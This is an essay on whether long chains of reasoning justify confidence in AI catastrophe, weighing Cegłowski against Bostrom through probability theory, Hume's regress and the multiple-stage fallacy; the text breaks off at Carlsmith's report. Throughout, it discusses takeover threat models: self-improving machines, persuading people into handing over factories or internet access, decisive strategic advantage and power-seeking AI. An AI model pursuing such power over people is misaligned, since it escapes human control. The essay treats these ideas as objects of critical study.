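# Can long chains of abstract reasoning justify confidence about distant technological catastrophes?

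## What does the charge against long abstract arguments say?

On 29 October 2016, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk at Web Camp Zagreb against the idea that artificial intelligence might wipe out humanity. The text is on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). He was arguing against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, which argues that machines far more intelligent than people could take control of the future and that humanity might not survive. Writers on the subject use "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that kills all humans or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

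Nobody has ever observed such an event, so anyone who warns of one has to argue for it step by step from things people do know. Cegłowski thought this was the problem. In a passage headed "String Theory For Programmers", he compares worry about AI to string theory, a branch of physics notorious for being hard to test. He says that both are fun to think about, and that no experiment possible with current technology can test AI risk. He charges that people who reach "preposterous conclusions" by many abstract steps, and "feel confident in their truth", are "the wrong people to be running a culture".

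Many people who have heard an argument about the end of the world will find Cegłowski's line appealing. Whether it is right depends on what it means and what sort of argument he had in mind.

### Six premises and a disaster

To his credit, Cegłowski sets out the argument he opposes before he attacks it. He ascribes six premises to Bostrom:

1. Thinking minds exist. People have them, so a thinking thing is possible in principle.
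2. The brain is ordinary matter that obeys ordinary physics. With enough knowledge and the right technology, someone could reproduce its workings in electronics. (The physicist Roger Penrose would disagree, Cegłowski notes, and so might the very religious.)
3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. Evolution produced the cheetah but had no direct route to the motorcycle, which is faster.
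4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster, by several factors of ten, before they run into physical limits.
5. A machine mind would work at the speed of electronics, in microseconds where people need hours. It could also move into a redesigned version of itself without having to grow up and go to school again.
6. Whatever goals an AI has, it will want to improve itself.

Cegłowski then gives the conclusion that Bostrom's readers are supposed to draw from these premises. Once a machine is as intelligent as a person, it no longer needs people to design its successors. It quickly redesigns itself until it reaches some natural limit, which may be far above human intelligence. It then persuades people to give it factories, custom-made DNA or an internet connection, and after that nobody can stop it. His example is a robot that a team has built to tell jokes. It rewrites itself repeatedly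 over a weekend alone in the lab, and on Monday the researchers and everyone else who hears it die laughing, although the robot has no hostility towards people and is only trying to be funny.

This argument is a chain of reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before and the conclusion depends on them all. If minds could run only on brains, for example, the speed of computers would not matter. The early premises are mild. Hardly anyone would deny that thinking minds exist, and Cegłowski himself says the premise about ordinary physics is easy for most people to accept. A listener who agrees to several such premises and then reaches the conclusion that humanity goes extinct can reasonably wonder how the argument got there.

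But Cegłowski accepts at least one long argument about doom. His talk opens with the calculation that convinced physicists at Los Alamos in 1945 that an atomic explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire. He thinks their confidence was justified because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. He therefore objects to long arguments in fields that have no such laws. He thinks the study of the mind is about where alchemy was in the seventeenth century, when diligent people asked good questions but lacked instruments precise enough to answer them.

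### Three claims in one sentence

Taken literally, the charge is only about who should run things. But it would have little force without two other claims behind it, one about arguments and one about the people who believe them. Written out separately, the claims are these:

- Long abstract arguments about things nobody can test cannot justify confidence in their conclusions.
- People who feel confident in such conclusions reason badly.
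- Such people should not lead a technical culture.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. A mathematician who believes a correct theorem because it came to her in a dream has reasoned badly, even though the theorem has a good proof. A careful reader may accept an argument with a flaw so well hidden that nobody has spotted it yet. His confidence is unjustified, but it would be harsh to call him a bad reasoner.

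Leadership is a separate question, because much of Cegłowski's worry is about attention. He imagines atomic scientists so absorbed in whether they might burn up the atmosphere that they forget they are also making nuclear weapons. Those scientists would be poor leaders even if their fear about the atmosphere were well founded. And a leader with one very odd belief might still serve a culture well if he kept that belief out of his decisions.

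The claims should be kept separate because evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. The talk describes the manners of Silicon Valley at length, citing rich men who think they are Batman and programmers who call other people "Non Player Characters". This is relevant to who should be in charge there, but it has very little bearing on whether a machine could redesign itself.

### Does the disaster follow from the premises?

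Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "All fish have gills; whales are fish; so whales have gills" is valid, although whales are not fish. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true, as in "All mammals breathe air; whales are mammals; so whales breathe air."

The six premises, as listed, do not make a valid argument for disaster. Even if all of them are true and a machine makes itself vastly more intelligent than any human, it might still be kind. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the argument must also assume that superintelligence does not bring benevolence with it. A tradition in ethics going back to Kant holds the opposite, that a more rational being would understand better what is moral and be better able to act on it.

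Bostrom (2012) had supplied this step in *The Superintelligent Will*, which defends his orthogonality thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Cegłowski's numbered list leaves the thesis out, although his example of the joke-telling robot depends on it. Later in the talk he rejects the thesis on the ground that complex minds probably have complex motives.

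Another critic, Benthall (2017), breaks Bostrom's argument into separate propositions in *Don't Fear the Reaper* so that readers can check the logic. One is that a machine's goals are unlikely to match human values. Another is that a system with a large enough lead in intelligence gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough of a technological edge to dominate the world. Neither is among Cegłowski's six premises, though he mocks the second at length, pointing out that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a cat carrier. Adding these two propositions gives the example chain at least eight links.

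Even with the gaps filled, an argument can fail because a word changes its meaning halfway. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) examines an objection of this kind from Müller and Cannon. They reduce the argument to two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They object that "intelligence" means something different in each premise, so the conclusion does not follow. A superintelligence, by Bostrom's definition, greatly outdoes people in virtually every domain of interest, and ethical reasoning is surely one of those. The orthogonality thesis, though, treats intelligence as mere skill at reaching whatever goal the machine has. A machine that was better than any human at ethics would presumably notice that it is wrong to kill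 everyone for the sake of paperclips.

Häggström replies that skill at reaching goals is the only kind of intelligence that either premise needs. Suppose something prompts a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips to consider caring about ecosystems instead. It would have to judge the switch by the number of paperclips, and by that standard it would almost always do better to keep its goal. It could think about ethics as well as anyone without finding a reason to change. Häggström admits that this is less certain if there are objective moral truths for such a machine to discover. His reply seems right for a machine built around a single explicit goal. Whether the machines people actually build are like that is an engineering question, which can't be answered by defining "intelligence" more carefully.

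Whether the premises are true is also harder to judge than the list suggests, and the premise about self-improvement is a good example. As Cegłowski words it, it goes further than Bostrom does: according to MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bostrom claims only that self-improvement is a useful subgoal for many goals, if it is feasible. And a machine that wants to improve itself may still manage it only slowly. Benthall shows what else the premise needs by means of Bostrom's own model of how intelligence grows:

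dI/dt = O / R

Here I is intelligence, O is the effort that goes into raising it, and R, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, is how strongly the system resists improvement. If the machine contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence and human researchers add a fixed amount, then O = aI + b. If R is constant, intelligence grows exponentially, which is the explosion. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, R also rises with intelligence, say as R = cI + d. Then as I becomes large, the growth rate approaches the constant a/c, and intelligence grows linearly. The machine's motive to improve itself is equally strong in both cases. Benthall grants that this does not settle the matter, since nobody knows how R behaves. But it does mean that a premise that seems to be about motives also contains a guess about how difficult research is.

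### How confident is "confident"?

We can almost never be certain that an argument about the future is sound, so the practical question is how much confidence it supports. A credence is a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) that expresses how likely a person takes a claim to be. Someone about to toss a fair coin should have a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads.

Most of the credences that matter in a chain of reasoning are conditional. The conditional probability P(B|A) is the probability of B assuming A is true. For example, the probability that the pavement is wet, given that it is raining, is close to 1 even in a desert, where it rarely rains. Similarly, a person might think it 90% likely that a machine as intelligent as a human would soon become far more intelligent, while doubting that anyone will ever build such a machine.

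Numbers like these are useful only if they match the world, which is called being well calibrated. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Showing this takes many forecasts, so a person who has made only one prediction, about a catastrophe that has not happened yet, has no track record.

Once confidence is treated as a matter of degree, the charge no longer clearly applies to Bostrom, its target. "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong," he writes in a passage reproduced in *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016), a blogger's selection. He adds that he placed each "might" and "probably" deliberately, and that even these are not enough. According to the book's summary of expert opinion, quoted in Brundage's review *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), human-level machine intelligence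 has a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and what follows could be extremely good or as bad as extinction. From this Bostrom concludes that the topic deserves a closer look. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, gives the book's central thesis as the claim that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion, which is itself "a serious possibility". Cegłowski gives the conclusion as "disaster", which is a much stronger claim and much easier to ridicule.

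Bostrom is still not a modest author. In the same passage from the preface, he calls the alternative views in the literature substantially worse than his own, including the view that people can ignore superintelligence for now. By the end of the book, he presents reducing existential risk as humanity's principal moral priority, at least from an impersonal and secular point of view. So he makes sweeping claims about what people ought to do, even though he is guarded about how likely any particular disaster is. Cegłowski partly recognizes this when he complains elsewhere in the talk that AI alarmists multiply enormous numbers by tiny probabilities to convince themselves that they must do strange things. That may well be a vice, but it isn't overconfidence, because someone who reasons from a tiny probability is not confident that the catastrophe will happen.

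### Visitors in robes

The discussion so far has taken the inside view, which judges a claim by the content of the argument for it. The outside view judges a claim by the record of similar claims and of the people who make them. Cegłowski explains the difference with a story in which people in robes and beads come to the door and announce that a UFO will visit Earth in two years, and that humanity must prepare. Someone taking the inside view would ask how they know and weigh their answers. Even if the visitors won the argument completely after an hour, someone taking the outside view would still see robed people who live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and would conclude from all their experience that the visitors belong to a cult.

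He has reason to distrust his own sense of being convinced. When he lived in Vermont he used to drive home at night through the forest, listening to a radio show full of conspiracy theorists, and would sometimes pull over under a streetlight, sure that a UFO was about to abduct him. (He credits the writer Scott Alexander with a name for the lesson, "epistemic learned helplessness".)

The outside view is most useful when there are similar cases to count. A family planning a new kitchen can estimate how long it will take from its own plans or from how long other people's kitchens took. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to underestimate the time and cost of what they plan, because they focus on the details of their own case and neglect how similar cases turned out. With the robed visitors, there is no such clear set of cases to count. To apply the outside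 view to a claim about AI, someone first has to decide what the claim resembles. Cegłowski groups it with the UFO cults, but it could also be grouped with the question that the Los Alamos physicists took seriously enough to calculate, and the record looks very different depending on the choice.

Others still do much the same. The computer scientist and entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan told the interviewer Yascha Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, that he could not categorically rule out extinction by AI, but would rank it with the chance that aliens land tomorrow. He called it "a made-up risk" that comes mainly from science fiction. He considers biological warfare and possibly nuclear war real risks because people understand them, which is close to Cegłowski's reason for trusting the physicists. Unlike many sceptics, Kaplan does not belittle the machines, and has argued that they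 may already amount to artificial general intelligence, or something like it. He can therefore hardly object to the premises about what a machine could be, so if the conclusion is wrong, the mistake must be in a later step. The popularity of films about killer robots may explain why so many people believe the conclusion, but it does not help anyone find that mistake.

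## How does doubt add up along a chain of reasoning?

A reader can go through an argument like Bostrom's, find no step to reject, and still not believe its prediction of disaster. This can be reasonable, because someone who is only fairly sure of each step should be less sure that they are all true, and much less sure if there are many steps.

### Multiplying the steps

Call the steps A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. The probability that they all hold is

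P(all hold) = P(A₁) × P(A₂|A₁) × P(A₃|A₁ and A₂) × …

where each step gets its probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. Imagine a hundred arguments in which every step is 90% likely in this sense. The first step holds in about 90 of them. The second holds in 90% of those 90, which leaves 81, and the third leaves 73. After ten steps only about 35 of the hundred arguments are still intact. If every step is 95% likely, about 60 survive, and at 99% about 90 do. The example chain about AI has at least eight links, so a reader who gave each of them 90% should think it about 43% likely that they all hold.

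These figures are easy to misuse, since multiplying enough badly judged numbers can make any conclusion look unlikely. They are also easy to misread, because the 35% is the probability that every step of the argument is right, and a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is wrong. For example, the argument "All fish breathe air; whales are fish; so whales breathe air" has two false premises and a true conclusion.

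To get the probability of the conclusion C, one has to add the cases in which some step fails and C is true anyway:

P(C) = P(C|all hold) × P(all hold) + P(C|some fail) × P(some fail)

In a valid argument, the conclusion is certain if all the steps hold, so the first part is 35%. Suppose C would still be 20% likely if at least one step failed. For example, people might gradually lose control of an AI even if it never improved itself in a sudden explosion. The second part is then 20% of the remaining 65%, or 13%, which makes the conclusion about 48% likely. The probability of the conclusion is therefore at least the product of the steps' probabilities. The two are equal only if C can't happen unless every step holds, as in a conjunctive argument.

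*Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* (Millican, 2018) contrasts an accumulator bet, which pays only if every horse in a series wins, with a message passed through a series of people. Each additional horse makes the bet less likely to pay, so a gambler with a long enough list should be nearly sure of losing. Each additional messenger also makes the message less likely to arrive intact, but someone who hears a hopelessly garbled report that a bridge has collapsed has no reason to feel sure that the bridge is standing. He should believe whatever he would have believed without the report. A person who loses faith in a long argument for catastrophe is usually in the same position, and what he should believe next depends on what else he knows.

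### The worst case

The product rule needs conditional probabilities, but people often have only a rough credence in each premise by itself. Ernest Adams, a philosopher at Berkeley, worked out how much those separate credences can guarantee about the conclusion. He defined the uncertainty of a claim as the probability that it is false. The uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits originally to Suppes in 1966. This is because a valid argument can have a false conclusion only if at least one premise is false, and the probability that at least one premise is false can't be greater than the sum of their separate probabilities of being false.

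If ten premises are each 95% likely, their uncertainties of 5% add up to 50%, so the conclusion is at least 50% likely. If each premise is only 90% likely, the uncertainties add up to 100%, so the conclusion's probability could be as low as zero.

| Credence in each of ten premises | Chance that all hold, if they are independent | Lowest possible probability of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 90% |
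| 95% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 35% | 0% |

Ten claims, each very likely, can together support a conclusion that is certainly false. In a raffle with ten tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 90% chance of losing, but they can't all lose. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox. If the raffle has twenty tickets and someone buys ten, each of her tickets has a 95% chance of losing, but the chance that all ten lose is only 50%. Multiplying 95% by itself ten times gives 60%, which is wrong because every losing ticket makes the remaining ones a little more likely to win. By the time nine have lost, the tenth has only a 91% chance of losing. Multiplying each ticket's chance of losing, given that the ones before it lost, gives exactly 50%.

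Premises can also be related so that they tend to be true together. If ten claims come from one witness, who is 90% likely to be right about everything and otherwise wrong about everything, then the chance that all ten are true is 90%. So when ten premises are each 90% likely, the chance that all of them are true can be anywhere from 0% to 90%, and the number of steps and the plausibility of each one by itself are not enough to determine it.

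The worst case applies only when the conclusion needs every premise, and in much good reasoning it doesn't. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people, of whom 629 say they are Democrats. It would be rash to conclude that exactly 629 of them are Democrats, because a single wrong answer could make that false. "At least 600 are Democrats" also rests on hundreds of answers, but it is much safer because it would still be true if 29 of the 629 were wrong. Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. By Adams and Levine's formula, the uncertainty of "at least 600" is then no more than 21%, however the errors are related to one another, while the uncertainty of "exactly 629" could be as high as 100%.

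### Believing every page and doubting the book

The preface paradox is a more familiar version of the same problem. An author has checked every statement in her book and believes each one, but in the preface she apologises for the mistakes that no doubt remain. She therefore also believes that at least one of the statements is false. Her beliefs can't all be true, yet she seems more sensible than an author who claims to have made no mistakes.

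This is less puzzling in terms of credences. If the book contains a thousand statements, each 99% likely to be true, she should expect about ten errors. If the errors are independent, the chance of having none is about one in 23,000. She can be very confident of any given page and almost certain that the book contains a mistake. Bostrom was in roughly this position when he wrote in his preface that many of his points were probably wrong.

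A chain of reasoning that needs every step fails if any one of them is wrong, whereas a book can usually contain a few mistakes, because a wrong date in one chapter does no harm to the next. It is therefore risky to accept such a chain one step at a time, because the reader may never ask how likely it is that every step is right.

### Mistakes in the reasoning itself

So far all the doubt has come from the premises, but people also make mistakes when they reason from premises to a conclusion, even if every step is easy.

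Many philosophers accept closure, the principle that if you have a justified belief and competently deduce something from it, you have a justified belief in the result. Schechter, in *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*, describes a thinker who starts from one justified premise and reaches a conclusion through a very long series of simple deductions, all of them competent. The thinker ought to suspect a mistake somewhere. (With a thousand steps and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a slip at each, the chance of at least one slip is about 63%.) Schechter argues that the thinker should therefore not believe the conclusion, despite being justified in believing the premise, and that closure therefore fails.

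Lasonen-Aarnio (2008), in *Single Premise Deduction and Risk*, argues that risk can accumulate in deduction from a single premise as well as from many. She considers the accumulation of risk the strongest argument against closure for many premises, and shows that it counts equally against closure for one. In her view, philosophers must either reject both principles or revise both.

Still, rechecking an argument can reduce doubt about its steps in a way that it can't reduce doubt about a shaky premise, such as one about what machines will be like. If every deduction in Schechter's example is valid, the conclusion is at least as probable as the premise, however many steps lie between them. The thinker can't be sure he made no mistake, but he can go through the steps again or ask a friend to. He may be right to withhold belief at first and then to believe the conclusion after a careful check.

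### Does checking wear belief away?

David Hume argued in "Of scepticism with regard to reason", a section of his 1739 *Treatise of Human Nature*, that if we checked our reasoning thoroughly, we would lose every belief we have.

Hume starts with mathematics. Its rules are certain, but people make mistakes in applying them, so a careful person should lower their confidence to reflect how often their reasoning has gone wrong before. All knowledge then becomes probability. But the person's estimate of their own reliability is another judgement that may be wrong. Allowing for that requires a third judgement, which requires a fourth, and so on without end. Hume held that each new doubt weakens the original belief, even when the check comes out favourably, and that no belief can survive an endless series of such reductions. Reason, followed strictly, would end in "a total extinction of belief and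 evidence".

Hume thought the argument contained no error, but he did not expect it to stop anyone from believing things. Nature, he wrote, makes us judge just as it makes us breathe, and after a second or third round of doubt the mind is straining too hard for further doubts to have much effect. He took this as evidence that belief owes more to feeling than to reasoning.

Jeanne Peijnenburg and David Atkinson found a flaw in the arithmetic. Their paper, *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius* (Peijnenburg and Atkinson, 2020), takes its title from an earlier philosopher's verdict on Hume's argument. Suppose a person adds up the first thousand whole numbers by hand and gets 500,500. Let A be the claim that this total is correct, B the claim that A has at least a certain probability, C the same sort of claim about B, and so on. Several well-known readers of Hume took the probability of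 A to be P(A|B) × P(B), and broke down P(B) in the same way. This produces an endless product of numbers below 1, which normally shrinks to zero. But it leaves out the possibility that A is true although B is false, as when a person misjudges how good he is at addition but still gets the right total.

Peijnenburg and Atkinson work through an example in which A is 90% likely if B is true and 50% likely if B is false, with the same figures at every higher level. If a person is sure of B, his credence in A is 90%. If he then doubts B but is sure of C, his credence in B falls to 90%, and his credence in A becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, which is 86%. Another round of doubt lowers it to 84.4%. Each reduction is two-fifths as large as the one before, so his credence in A never falls below five-sixths, or about 83%. With different figures, further doubts can raise it. Hume's readers left out the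 second term of the sum, which covers the chance that A is true and B is false. Someone who takes 35% for the probability of the conclusion in the ten-step argument makes the same mistake.

Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid gave an older reply. He thought that if I check my work and find no mistake, I should become more confident, even if the check is fallible. Millican agrees that this is a serious problem for Hume, but points out that it does not refute him. An accumulator bet, which wins only if every selection wins, becomes less likely to win with each uncertain selection added. Additional witnesses, however, usually raise the probability of what they report, even if each is only 51% likely to tell the truth. Hume never explained why checking one's work should be more like the bet than like the witnesses.

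Millican's own objection is that reason does not require anyone to keep reassessing their own reliability for ever. Suppose a man has solved a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if he got it wrong. His records show that he solves 95% of such equations correctly, so it makes sense for him to pay up to $50 for insurance against a mistake. If he doubts that figure, he can recount his past results. But he probably has few records of how well he estimates his own reliability, and none of how well he assesses those estimates. Once he has no more evidence to check, he learns nothing about the equation by doubting further. Even if he learned that his estimates had run 3% too high, his answer would still be far more likely to be right than any other.

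This seems to me the stronger objection, and some would call it decisive, because it explains why the first check is useful but the tenth is not.

Someone with a track record should use it as evidence, but the mere thought that one might be wrong about being wrong is not evidence of anything. Hume himself noticed that an algebraist grows more confident each time he checks his proof, and more confident still when his friends approve of it.

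### Chains and cables

Haack's *From the Chain to the Cable* quotes the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who advised in 1868 that philosophical reasoning should be like a cable rather than a chain. A cable's fibres may be very slender if there are enough of them and they are closely connected, while a chain is no stronger than its weakest link. A chain of reasoning can be even weaker than its weakest link. In the ten-step example, each link is 90% likely to hold, but the chance that all ten hold is only 35%.

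The arithmetic of cables is easiest in odds. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a local restaurant has closed, or odds of 1 to 9. A friend tells you it has, and you judge that she is three times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false. Her report triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. A second, equally reliable friend who walked past separately brings them to 9 to 9, or 50%. A third brings them to 27 to 9, or 75%, so three reports that are each weak evidence have together made an unlikely claim likely.

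But if all three friends read the same post online, the second and third reports may add nothing, and you should stay at 25%. Arguments can also share a source. Three arguments for AI catastrophe that all assume the orthogonality thesis look independent, but if the thesis is false, they may all fail together.

Another of Adams and Levine's examples shows how much independence matters. Someone compares ten objects in pairs, making 45 comparisons, and finds every pair equal. If each finding is 10% uncertain, then on logic alone, the conclusion that all ten are equal could be as much as 50% uncertain. But if the errors are independent, and every pattern of equal and unequal objects was equally likely at the start, even comparisons that are right only two-thirds of the time leave an uncertainty of about 2%. Adams and Levine call such inferences "deceptively deductive" because they look like pure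 logic but get most of their strength from an assumption about how errors happen, which only experience can support.

### Seventeen million lines

Mathematicians rely on chains of reasoning far longer than any argument about AI. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical reasoning. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

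Each step in a formal proof either follows from what comes before or it doesn't. If it does, its conditional probability is exactly 1, and multiplying the probabilities of 17 million such steps still gives 1. If each line instead had an independent one-in-a-million chance of hiding a mistake, the chance that the whole proof was sound would be about one in 24 million. The only doubt left about a formal proof is whether the checking was reliable, and that doubt hardly grows with the proof's length. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code, the kernel, checks the logic against basic axioms. The doubt is therefore about one program that applies the same rules to every line, whereas a human reader would have millions of chances to lose concentration.

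In another section of the *Treatise*, *Of Unphilosophical Probability*, Hume asked why people remain sure that Julius Caesar existed when the evidence has passed through countless copies. He answered that the links are all of the same kind. Each depends on the fidelity of printers and copyists, so someone who understands one step understands them all. He thought an equally long chain with a different kind of link at each step would leave no conviction at the end.

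A kernel can still have bugs, so the checkers used several, written in different programming languages. The same bug is unlikely to turn up in all of them, so if one kernel misses an error in the very long chain, another will probably catch it. Mint reports that two of the kernels come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

The checkers also had to make sure that the proof proved the right statement. Code can run perfectly and still fail to answer the question if someone has weakened or changed the statement, as menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out. It helped that mathematicians had put the hypothesis into Lean before anyone had a proof; *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a formal statement of it. The checkers confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the original hypothesis and used no additional unproven assumptions,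 according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

All this justified confidence in the proof before anyone understood the argument. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understood it yet. So neither the length nor the abstractness of a chain of reasoning is enough to make confidence in it unreasonable.

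However, the proof has a great advantage over any argument about the future, because its central theorems depend only on three standard axioms of mathematics and it has no premises about the world. An argument about AI has several such premises, and Lean can't test them. For example, a computer could check what follows from any assumption about recalcitrance in Bostrom's model of how intelligence grows, but not which assumption is true of real machines. It also couldn't check whether a formal definition of "intelligence" matches what Bostrom's readers have in mind, whereas mathematicians agreed long ago on an exact definition of the zeros of the zeta function.

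If someone wrote out the whole eight-link argument in Lean and every checker accepted it, the reasoning would be as secure as reasoning can be. But if a reader gave each of the eight premises a 90% probability, Adams's bound would guarantee only that the conclusion is at least 20% likely.

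## Can splitting an argument into steps make the answer too low?

In August 2015, Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He had outlined "six stages of doom" for Trump's campaign, and in September he raised his estimate only to about 5%, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge*. Trump won the nomination.

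Someone who gives each of six stages a 50% chance will get 1.6% for all six, which is close to Silver's figure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, used the forecast as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an event look improbable by listing many stages and multiplying badly judged probabilities. If this mistake is common, a reader who sees only a 43% chance that all eight links in the argument about AI hold may be reassured merely because the list is long.

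### Three ways to get it wrong

Yudkowsky described three faults, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in a reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). The main one is failing to use conditional probabilities. Yudkowsky suspected that when Silver judged Trump's chances of collecting enough delegates between March and June, he was still picturing the Trump of the previous summer, when he should have pictured one who had already won everything up to March.

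This can make a large difference. Suppose there was an even chance in August 2015 that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of getting through each stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. His chance of getting through the first stage was then 50%. But if he got through it, he was probably strong, which raises his chance at the second stage to 82%, and at the third to 89%. His chance of getting through all six is about 27%, which is 17 times the result of using 50% for every stage. Yudkowsky added that even people who know the rule find this hard to get right, because imagining Trump winning four stages changes their minds much less than watching him do it.

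Another fault is forgetting that there may be several ways to reach a stage, so not everything on the list has to happen. Yudkowsky didn't think this had mattered much in Silver's case. The last fault is favoring middling probabilities. If an event is 90% likely and is divided into ten equally difficult steps, each step needs a probability of about 99%. Many people feel that 99% is immodest and settle for something like 90%, which makes the total far too low. Adding more steps lowers it further, so someone who wants a low answer can get one this way.

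A single surprise does not prove that a forecast was bad, since events with a 2% chance happen about one time in fifty. But Silver wrote in May 2016, "We didn't just get unlucky: We made a big mistake." Grindley quotes this in *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right* and adds that Silver had not based his early dismissals of Trump on the numbers. A rival forecaster, in the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, thought it had been possible to recognise Trump as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016. So the six stages may have mainly made a hunch Silver already had look like a calculation, rather than caused his mistake.

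### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky's other example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was one of Kaufman's own posts. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him, meaning that an organisation would freeze his body when he died and someone would eventually revive him. He listed everything that could go wrong and multiplied the chances of avoiding each problem.

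Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and had said so in a footnote. For example, he thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a society able to scan a frozen brain would probably have very cheap computers. He also saw brain simulation as the only main route to success. He put the chance of doctors reviving the body itself below 0.1%, because the chemicals that protect tissue from freezing are so toxic. He wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up, so he had not been looking for a low answer.

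He admitted to some trouble with middling probabilities. His first version had so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75% chance of failure for miscellaneous reasons. He fixed this, but Yudkowsky still considered the list a trick.

Kaufman also pointed out that two failures are too few to discredit a method, and that businesses use the same method all the time. For example, if 1,000 people visit an online shop, 20% look at a lamp, 30% of those put it in their basket and half of those pay, the shop sells 30 lamps. Marketers call this a conversion funnel. Kaufman says these estimates are imperfect but much better than guessing the final figure directly.

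This defends the arithmetic well, but it is weaker as a defence of using the arithmetic for AI. A shop can count how many people who put a lamp in their basket go on to pay for it, so its figures are conditional even if no one remembers the rule. If the owner is wrong about one step, she will find out within a week. But no one can count how many civilisations that built a dangerous AI went on to lose control of it.

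### Detailed stories and long lists

People who don't split an argument into steps make mistakes too. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In their best-known experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination and social justice. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

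Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although an invasion of Poland is only one of many things that might cause a break. The added detail made the story easier to believe even though it made it less likely to be true. A vivid account of an AI taking over the world that names a laboratory, a date and a plan could easily have the same effect.

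Splitting such a story into steps is a natural remedy, but a list can lead people to overlook what it omits. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the reasons why a car might fail to start into branches such as the battery and the fuel system. Some people saw the whole tree, and others saw one with several branches missing. The second group should have given a much higher probability to the remaining branch for all other problems, but they raised it far too little. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

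In 1994, Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory, called support theory, on results like this. According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and an event seems more likely when its description spells out the ways it could happen. When Tversky and Koehler asked separately about deaths from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the estimates added up to more than people gave for "natural causes" as a whole.

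The multiple-stage fallacy seems to be another case of the same effect, because a list of six things that must go right for Trump is also a list of six ways he could lose. The forecaster gives each way of losing some probability, so defeat seems more likely as the list grows. Listing the ways AI could destroy humanity should likewise make catastrophe seem more likely.

Researchers have tested whether splitting up a question improves the answer, but mostly with questions about quantities. Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong reported in 1994 that it helped people estimate very large and unfamiliar numbers, and found less reason to use it for ordinary ones. These results are weaker evidence about estimating the probability of a single event that has never happened, because researchers can't look up the right answer afterwards.

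### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Joseph Carlsmith considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain by having power over people. To estimate the probability that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, he gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

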